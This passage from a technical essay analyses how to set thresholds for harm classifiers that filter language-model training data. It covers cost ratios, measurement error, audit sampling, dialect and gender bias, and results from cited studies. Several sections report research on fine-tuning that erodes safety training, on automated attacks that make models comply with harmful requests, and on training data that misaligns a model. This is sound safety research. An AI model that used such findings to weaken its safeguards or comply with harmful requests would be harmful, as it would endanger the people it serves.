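Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the threshold should be 0.4, which implies that missing a harmful document is 1.5 times as bad as losing a harmless one. If the highest F1 is only 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the implied ratio rises to 4. Improving the classifier would thus lower the implied ratio, although the harm from a missed document is the same. Only a very poor classifier, with a highest F1 of about 0.095, would give the ratio of 20 to 1.

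Lipton and colleagues also point out that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by flagging everything. For a harm with 1% prevalence, doing so would give an F1 of 0.02 and remove the entire corpus.

Maximum F1 is more defensible for comparing filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used it by default to compare two ways of removing medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a follow-up on the same topic, set different thresholds on a single classifier's scores for different purposes. The table's precision at maximum F1 is inferred from the F1 of 0.78 in *DETER*.

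| Cut | Medical documents caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 5% of the text | 51% | 0.94 |
| Maximum F1 | 85% | About 0.72 |
| Highest-scoring 20% of the text | 99% | 0.45 |

Glarou and Jaggi chose the 20% cut for filtering because the threshold that maximizes F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. By these figures, this change removes about six more non-medical documents for each additional medical one. That is well worth it if missing a medical document is 20 times as bad as removing a non-medical one.

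The wider cut might not be worthwhile for a rarer topic. The published rates imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical. If the topic made up 1% and the classifier made errors at the same rates, the wider cut would remove about 60 harmless documents for each additional harmful one, and its precision would be 8%. The 99% recall is measured against labels from a language model. That model reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand, so recall against human judgement is less certain.

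#### The human flag rate

A developer can also pick the threshold at which the classifier flags the same share of a labelled sample as people did. This is a sensible way to correct LLM graders, whose yes-or-no answers are usually too strict. Yue found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of Civil Comments texts as toxic and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57%, compared with 7.6% for crowd raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine language models on a Rasch scale fitted to human ratings of hate speech, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median person.

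In Yeste and Rosso's comparison, thresholds matched to the annotators' rate gave a total number of mentions within 1% of the correct figure, while thresholds tuned for F1 gave a total 28% too high. The two kinds of threshold had the same average F1 on individual sentences. The totals for single languages were still wrong, partly because annotation habits differed. Annotators found a value in 30% of the English sentences and 86% of the Hebrew ones.

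If the threshold is set so that the filter flags as many texts as people would, false positives and false negatives are equal in number and cancel in the total. That helps when counting toxic comments but not when filtering, because the filter still removes harmless texts and keeps harmful ones. Dhara and Sheth's classifier flagged 314 comments, almost exactly the right number, but missed 38% of the toxic ones. If missing a harmful text is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the filter should flag far more texts than people would.

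#### High recall

OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, are an early example of prioritizing recall. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company wanted to remove all the violent and sexual images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching the model new things later through further training would be much easier than making it forget something it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

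The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in image captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. They had applied a very low threshold to a broad category instead of defining the unwanted content more precisely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This recovered training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

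*Deep Ignorance* also errs on the side of removing too much. Its classifier for dangerous biology removes documents that score above 0.0105, and this removed about 5% of the data for the final training phase. If the score is read as a probability, this threshold implies that keeping a dangerous document is 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The true ratio is probably higher, since about a third of the classifier's training examples were dangerous documents, a far larger share than in web text. A ratio in the hundreds may be reasonable for biological weapons, but would be hard to defend for rude comments.

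#### Results of trained models

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to train small models on data filtered at several thresholds and compare them. Developers of quality filters already do this. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) tried thresholds from 2 to 5 on a graded score for medical text and found that 2.5 worked best. *FLUX* (2026) compared five pairs of thresholds and chose the one with the highest benchmark average, 0.5065. The other four scored between 0.5012 and 0.5028, so the differences may be little more than noise. Testing a harm filter this way would need one benchmark for the unwanted ability and another for everything else, and someone would still have to decide how much other ability to give up to reduce the unwanted one.

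### Measurement error near the cut

However the developer chooses the threshold, errors in the scores blur it. For ratings, the typical size of the error follows from their spread and reliability:

error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a reliability of 0.68 for single ratings of toxicity. If single ratings on a 1-to-7 scale have that reliability and, for illustration, a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one rating has a typical error of 1.5 × √0.32, or about 0.85 points. The mean of 15 ratings has a typical error of 0.85 / √15, or about 0.22 points.

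If the threshold is 4, a document that would average 4.5 over a very large panel belongs above it. A single rating would still fall below 4 about 28% of the time, compared with about 1% for the mean of 15 ratings.

To estimate how many documents could fall on the wrong side of the threshold because of measurement error, a developer can count those that score within 1.96 standard errors of it. The table shows the results for a collection whose ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 3.

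| Ratings averaged | Typical error | Band around a threshold of 4 | Documents in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.3 to 5.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 42% |
| 15 | 0.22 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 20% |

Most documents in the band are on the correct side of the threshold, but the developer can't tell which ones from the scores alone. A web corpus would have far fewer documents in the band, because most of its pages are plainly harmless. The developer should use the actual distribution of scores to count the documents in the band, and estimate the error from documents rated near the threshold, where raters disagree more than elsewhere.

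The filter usually uses a machine's scores, with human ratings only as the reference. The LLM graders in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test differed from the human average by an average of 0.61 points per sentence. If those errors are normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.76, and the band around a threshold of 4 runs from 2.5 to 5.5.

A consistent bias in scores shifts the effective threshold without making it less precise. Using a scale from −3 to 3 raised toxicity scores by an average of 0.31 points. In the illustrative collection, the same shift in single ratings would increase the share of documents scoring above 4 from 25% to 32%.

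### Testing the threshold

A random sample of the corpus is a poor test because it contains so few harmful texts. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found hateful threats in 0.017% of the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about two. To audit their labels, they instead drew, for each category, ten texts that raters had labelled as undesired and ten that their classifier had scored above 0.5.

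The best sample for testing a threshold covers the range of scores and is densest around the threshold. *BERT-Beta* (2021) divided the scores of news articles into seven bands and drew 100 articles from each. OpenAI similarly chose a threshold for cleaning its DALL·E 3 image labels by having people check 1,024 images spread evenly over the ranked scores. A developer with a threshold of 0.05 might use two narrow bands below it (0.01 to 0.03 and 0.03 to 0.05), two above it (0.05 to 0.07 and 0.07 to 0.10), and one wide band at each end.

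Next, several people should rate each text without seeing its score. They should answer the question that defines harm for this filter and come from the population whose judgement the developer has decided to use. Three to five ratings per text are enough to estimate the average for a score band, but not to judge a single disputed text.

The share of "harmful" votes should then rise from each score band to the next. If the share is the same just below the threshold as just above it, the filter is separating those documents almost at random, and moving the threshold slightly would change which documents it removes without making the removals better. If the share falls as the score rises, something is wrong with the grader.

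Each share needs an interval. The number of texts required for a margin of error m, with one vote on each text, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 texts per band in the worst case, p = 0.5. Five votes on each text would narrow the margin to about 2.9 points if the texts' true vote shares have a standard deviation of 0.2.

A low threshold requires more texts. With 385 texts and a share of 5%, the interval runs from about 3% to 7%, which means cost ratios from about 35 down to 13. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus one percentage point takes about 1,800 texts.

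Estimating how much harm the filter misses is harder still. In the corpus of a million documents, the loose threshold keeps 941,500 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. If a developer checks 385 of the kept documents and finds none harmful, the true share of harmful documents could still be as high as 0.8%, or more than 7,000 documents. To show that the share is below 0.1%, the developer would have to check about 3,000 documents and find none harmful. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI searched for images that resembled known misses. This is a good way to find more misses, but it doesn't estimate how many there are.

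#### Sources and dialects

The developer should repeat the test for each important source and dialect, since an average over the corpus can hide large differences between them. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and in standard American English. The model wrongly flagged more of the African American English posts at every threshold. The median score for these posts was about 0.05, while most of the standard American English posts scored close to zero. A filter that removed posts with raw scores above 0.05 would therefore remove about half of the African American English posts. Since no single threshold fixes this, the developer needs separate calibration for each dialect or a better classifier.

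Testing six groups in each of six bands, with 385 texts per combination, would require 13,860 texts. Testing only the two bands next to the threshold reduces this to 4,620. A quicker first check needs no ratings. OpenAI compared how often selected words appeared in captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes and revealed the difference between "woman" and "man". This check can't show whether the removals were justified, but the developer can use it to decide where to collect ratings first.

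#### Changes to the grader

A threshold needs a new test whenever the model, prompt or scale changes, even if the new scores agree well with the old ones. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that the rank correlation between LLM toxicity scores and human labels changed by less than 0.01 on average from one prompting strategy to another. But rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If a new prompt added 0.3 to every score, the correlation would stay the same and many documents would cross the threshold.

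The easiest precaution is to keep the rated texts from the bands around the threshold, score them again after each change, and count how many cross the threshold. Some will cross even if nothing has changed, so the developer should compare the count with that from an unchanged rerun. When Yue repeated the same grading, 2.4% of Claude Haiku's labels changed.

### A third treatment for the middle band

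So far, the filter has either kept or removed every document. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises cost-sensitive learning for forcing this choice even when the prediction is too uncertain to act on. Documents with uncertain predictions could instead go to a reviewer.

The cost rule also applies when documents can be sent for review. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than keeping a document when p > R/C2, and cheaper than removing it when p < 1 − R/C1. If C2 is 20 times C1 and R is half of C1, the developer should keep documents below 0.025, remove those above 0.5 and review the rest. The example settings in CuratorKIT send scores between 0.1 and 0.5 to review, which is what the rule gives for the same R if C2 is only five times C1.

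Review is worthwhile only when R is below C1 × C2 / (C1 + C2), which is 0.95 of C1 in this example, so checking a document must cost less than losing a harmless one. A person's time almost always costs more than that when the document is one web page among hundreds of millions. Even in this small corpus, reviewing the 58,500 documents flagged by the loose threshold would take 975 hours at one minute each. Human review makes more sense for small, valuable collections such as textbooks, or for a sample that will also be used to improve the classifier.

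A second automated grader can recheck flagged documents with little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents for the final training phase. Sending those documents to a classifier reduced the removals to 4.96%, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Even with this second stage in both training phases, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The second grader has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will repeat them.

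Another option is to keep the document and treat only the harmful passages. Rathi and Radford score each token, which is a word or part of a word. They either let the model read the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them, or replace those tokens with a placeholder. This keeps the harmless part of a mixed page but requires a classifier that works on single tokens. Having a language model rewrite the passage would leave more natural text, but generating text takes far more computation than scoring it, and the developer would have to check that the rewrite removed the harm without changing the facts.

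Tagging sacrifices the least training data. The developer adds a marker to doubtful documents during training, so that the model can learn to associate the marker with that kind of text and produce less of it when the marker is absent. The model still learns the content, which is acceptable for crude jokes and sarcasm but not for instructions on making a weapon.

Glarou and Jaggi use two thresholds to make a different three-way split. They keep the lowest-scoring 80% of the text, discard the next 15%, and train the model to become worse at predicting documents from the top 5%. Training the model this way on a harmless document would damage abilities they want to keep, which is worse than discarding the document, so this treatment has the stricter threshold.

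## How label errors and thresholds affect the data and the trained model

A filter's mistakes tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of text, and a model trained on the filtered data learns less about what those texts describe. To find out which texts are most affected, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same five samples of about 100,000 English web pages from Common Crawl. They found the sentences that name a real person and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the share of these mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

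| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (mostly sexual terms) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
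| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The five filters that look for harmful language removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men of the same origin, apart from one tie for Perspective. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men.

The filters have little effect on the overall gender balance. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. This change is much smaller than the imbalance already present in the web text. But the filters affect some women more than others. Among Western women, they most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer may well want to remove pornography, but a filter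 that matches words will also remove a news report about a pornographic actor's court case.

### The same threshold on different classifiers

Perspective and profanity-check both give continuous scores, and Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more on either. Perspective flagged 459 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's 459, so the two tools may rank sentences similarly and differ mainly because profanity-check gives higher scores. A developer could test this by lowering Perspective's threshold until it also flagged 2,155 sentences, then comparing the two sets.

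Changing the threshold would not make profanity-check and the FastText classifier agree. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, a similar number to profanity-check, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of them. Together the two flagged about 3,860 sentences, and both flagged a quarter of those. They must rely on different features of the text.

The last two filters in the table select pages that resemble well-written sources, and they remove less harmful text than random removal would. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones, which raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text by about a quarter.

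### What human readers would have kept

These comparisons can't show which filter was right, because nobody read the sentences. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) included human judgements in its audit of four filters and three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The filters were the two word lists, the FastText classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

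The two classifiers give continuous scores, and the audit applied the default threshold released with each. Among sentences that mention men, the Dolma classifier flagged 23.5% and HateBERT 0.1%. At that rate, filtering with HateBERT has practically no effect on these sentences, although it might still rank them well. Its default threshold may suit posts from abusive forums, where high scores are common, but be far too high for ordinary web pages.

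The guardrails agreed best with the simplest filter, the Shutterstock list, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other.

The next table shows how often five of the systems flagged sentences about different groups.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
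|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are far higher than those for ordinary web text because of how Stranisci and colleagues chose the sentences. They say that at least one of the four filters had flagged each sentence. That can't be quite right, since the four filters' rates for men would then add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. But the sample clearly contains many flagged sentences.

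In such a sample, a higher rate for one group does not prove that the group loses more text. Suppose the filters flag 5% of sentences about women and 5% of sentences about men. If sexual words cause three in five of the flags for women and two in five for men, the Shutterstock list will show rates of 60% and 40%, although both groups lose the same share of their text. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions of women in their benchmark and found a result in the same direction, so the finding for women is fairly secure. Neither study counted all mentions of transgender people.

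The highest rates are for sentences that mention Central America, of which the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that most of these sentences came from one kind of page, probably pornographic advertising. Reading a few dozen of them would show whether they did.

Two linguistics students then judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and could describe the harm that might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54). One example, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, explains how people scrape a wart to examine it.

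The filters are probably more precise than this on ordinary text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Even a precision of 11.5% justifies removing flagged sentences if keeping a harmful sentence is at least eight times as bad as losing a harmless one. It is more worrying that the two students seem to have found the flagged sentences no worse than the rest. They agreed on 85% of sentences with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each wanted to remove about 17% of the whole sample if they were equally strict, compared with 11.5% of the flagged sentences. This comparison depends on how the study combined their answers.

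The audit also found possible misses. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's cases concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. Lowering the filters' thresholds would catch few of these cases, because their scores don't measure intellectual property or privacy problems.

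### Text about harm and text that promotes it

Many wrongly flagged sentences discuss something harmful without encouraging it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a Microsoft paper, labels harmful web pages "Topical" or "Toxic" according to their intent. It also provides a prompt for LLM graders and a filtering model called HarmFormer. A severity scale alone can miss this difference in intent, because a grader that responds to the subject will score a history of lynching higher than a petty insult. With separate labels for intent, a developer could keep the history and still set a strict threshold for abuse.

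In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) rate the severity of five kinds of harm, such as racial bias and violence, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A text that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively gets 0, and one that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence gets 3.

The corpus required a new scale because it consists of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A classifier trained on web text gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". In one newspaper collection, a word on a common blocklist always referred to female dogs or other animals. Applying a web filter to such an archive would remove harmless text that is hard to replace.

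Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 grade two million samples and trained their own classifier on the grades. They used just 15 human-labelled passages to choose the model and refine its prompt. Even if the model had matched the human labels on all 15, its true error rate could have been as high as 18%. Some errors do less harm, though, because Arnett and colleagues add a content warning to mildly toxic texts and have a model rewrite the worst. A harmless text that wrongly gets a 1 stays in the corpus with an unnecessary warning.

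### Training on only the safest documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web documents from 0 to 5, treated them according to their grade, and tested how different treatments change the trained model.

| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unsafe content | Keep |
| 1 | Mild profanity, non-explicit references to alcohol | Rewrite in an educational style |
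| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical advice without a disclaimer, brief mentions of politics or religion | Rewrite in an educational style |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of self-harm | Rewrite in an educational style |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of violence | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private data | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

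The grader assigns the highest level that applies, so a single insult is enough to give a long article a score of 2. The rubric also combines several kinds of harm in one number, so if insults and home remedies both score 2, no threshold can remove the insults and keep the home remedies.

Maini and colleagues graded each document with two models, Qwen2.5-7B prompted with the rubric and a small classifier trained on grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They used the higher of the two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. If each grader missed 20% of unsafe documents and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, and their errors were independent, the higher score would miss only 4% of unsafe documents but wrongly flag nearly 10% of safe ones. Real graders share some errors, so both effects would be smaller. In the study's comparison, the combined score filtered more strictly than the classifier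 alone and overrated more documents whose reference score was 0.

The reference scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, and the paper doesn't report how well its scores agree with people's. Human scores did help show that Llama models were poor graders, since they often gave 4 or 5 to documents that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One Llama model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

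Maini and colleagues then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. They gave each model safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the safety training. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after this training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average on standard benchmarks |
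|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten documents from levels 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals based on levels 4 and 5 | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Marking unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining, in addition to all these treatments, lowered attack success to about 8%.

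Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm the five-point rise. The threshold was also very strict, since the filter removed everything that either grader scored 1 or more, including mild profanity and passing mentions of politics. None of the mixtures keeps the original documents at levels 0 to 3 and drops only levels 4 and 5, which is closer to what most developers would do. The experiment is therefore evidence against the strictest threshold and for rewriting, but it doesn't show at which threshold removal starts to make the model less safe.

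An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found that filtering out toxic text makes a model generate less of it but also makes the model less able to identify it. Later fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. A developer building a moderation tool may therefore prefer a looser threshold than one building a writing assistant.

### What wrong labels do to the trained model

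The labels, the threshold and the amount of data all differ between the models in these studies, so the effect of wrong labels is hard to isolate. Rathi and Radford isolated it by deliberately adding errors to the labels of a good filter, which targeted medical knowledge rather than toxicity.

They measured success by how much less computation a model needs to learn medicine from unfiltered text than from filtered text. When the filter removed medical tokens, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained on filtered text. When the filter removed whole documents, it needed about 1/30.

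The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If a share r of its labels is then flipped at random, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − [0.89 × (1 − r) + 0.11 × r]

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. If errors are equally common in medical and other text, the filter lets through 1.7 times as much medical text as before.

Even a small increase in label error made filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less. This may be because the same increase in error adds proportionally less leaked text when the error rate is already high. Raising the error rate from 11% to 12% increases the leaked medical text by 9%, while raising it from 40% to 41% increases it by only 2.5%.

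Random label flips affect a surgery textbook as often as an article about healthy eating, whereas raters disagree mostly about borderline texts like the article. A filter that made the same number of errors, but only on borderline texts, would probably leak a smaller amount of useful medical knowledge. Systematic errors could be worse than random ones. For example, a filter that passes every politely written guide to growing pathogens leaks complete instructions instead of scattered fragments.

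#### How a poor classifier can still filter well

Rathi and Radford argue that a low threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the model and its training run are large enough. Suppose a filter has to remove half of all harmless text to catch 99% of the medical text. The model can still learn history or programming from the remaining half, especially if the developer has plenty of data and computation, but the 1% of medical text that gets through is too little for it to learn much medicine.

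They tested this by training models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at different thresholds. Stricter filtering moved the larger models closer to the goal of poor medical performance and good general performance, but it also made every model somewhat worse overall. However, the tests used the team's best classifier at low thresholds. A classifier that ranks text badly would have to remove much more text than the best one to reach the same recall, so the tests support the argument only indirectly.

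The argument is also weaker for toxicity, because more computation can't replace a subject that is missing from the data. The filter comparisons show that the harmless text a loose threshold removes, unlike a random half of the corpus, can contain a disproportionate share of text about women, or nearly everything written about some subject.

#### Labels for documents and labels for tokens

Labelling single tokens is expensive, so Rathi and Radford tried giving every token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens, and their filters still worked, but became less effective as models grew. "Catheter" appears mostly in medical documents and "Tuesday" appears in all kinds, so a classifier can learn that "catheter" is the medical word even when every word in a medical document has the same label.

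To test whether a strong classifier can learn from a weak one's imperfect labels, they also had a weak classifier label half the training data and trained a much larger one on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weak one for tokens but was consistently less accurate for documents. One likely reason is that there are many more tokens than documents, so errors in individual token labels have more chance to cancel out.

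The token filter was far more effective than the document filter, even though its classifier had a lower F1 against its reference labels (0.89 versus 0.94), because it can remove the harmful parts of a page and keep the rest. A developer who compared only the classifiers' F1 scores would have chosen the less effective filter.

### Whether harm scores find the data that weakens safety

A filter can also fail when every label is correct, because the text that people call harmful may not be the text that makes a model unsafe. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of searching Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning chatbots, for examples that make a model unsafe.

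The first was an LLM grader, Qwen 3 8B, which scored each example with the 0-to-5 rubric from *Safety Pretraining*. The second was gradient tracing. A gradient describes how training on an example would change a model's internal numbers. Reddy and colleagues used a small model to calculate a compressed gradient for each example, then compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe chatbot responses. An example scores high if training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on unsafe responses, whatever its text looks like.

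For each method, they removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack then made the model comply with harmful requests, averaged over three training runs. The standard errors range from 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

| Share of examples removed | LLM grader | Gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
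| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Gradient tracing was clearly better than the LLM grader when the filter removed 20% of the examples. It was also better at 20% on two other small models. For Qwen 3 1.7B, it cut attack success from 47.7% to 37.0%, while the LLM grader left it at 47.3%. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed about the same.

Much of the LLM grader's failure at 20% probably comes from its six-level scale. Many examples have the same score, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at the cut randomly. The LLM filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples from each of seven very different subsets, including mathematics, programming and science. A random draw among examples with the same score would produce such uniform rates.

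If that score was 0, the number of examples the grader actually objected to can be estimated. Let x be the share of examples that scored above 0. The filter removed all of these and about 15.5% of the others, for a total of 20%:

x + 0.155 × (1 − x) = 0.20

This gives x = 0.053, so only about 5% of the examples scored above 0, and nearly three quarters of the removals were random. The attack results fit this estimate, since removing 20% of the examples entirely at random gave an attack success of 40.0%, close to the grader's 39.0%.

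The fairest comparison is therefore at 5%, where the grader was still removing examples it had scored as unsafe. There the two methods differed by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. The advantage of gradient tracing is that it can also rank the other 95%, which the grader scored as equally safe. A developer who plans to remove a fixed share of the data should first check how many documents have each score, because if that share is larger than the flagged share, the filter will choose the additional documents at random.

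Many of the examples that gradient tracing removed would not seem harmful to a human rater, such as programs that failed with an error message and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they did not test whether removing only such examples makes a model safer. More generally, data that people and graders judge harmless can still misalign a model.

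Harmful text can also be useful. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Those trained on more of it produced more toxic output at first, but they were better at recognising toxicity and easier to make less toxic through later training or correction. The proposed explanation is that these models represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. Too much toxic data, however, seemed to make the models harder to correct. The benefit also depends on the developer making the correction, because a model released straight after pretraining would only be more toxic.

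Removing knowledge seems to work differently from removing toxic text. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. They suggest that the model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar material. Recognising an insult is harder, because the words are familiar and only their use is toxic. This is another reason to filter dangerous knowledge more strictly than rudeness, provided that the filter can remove only the dangerous passages, because the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.
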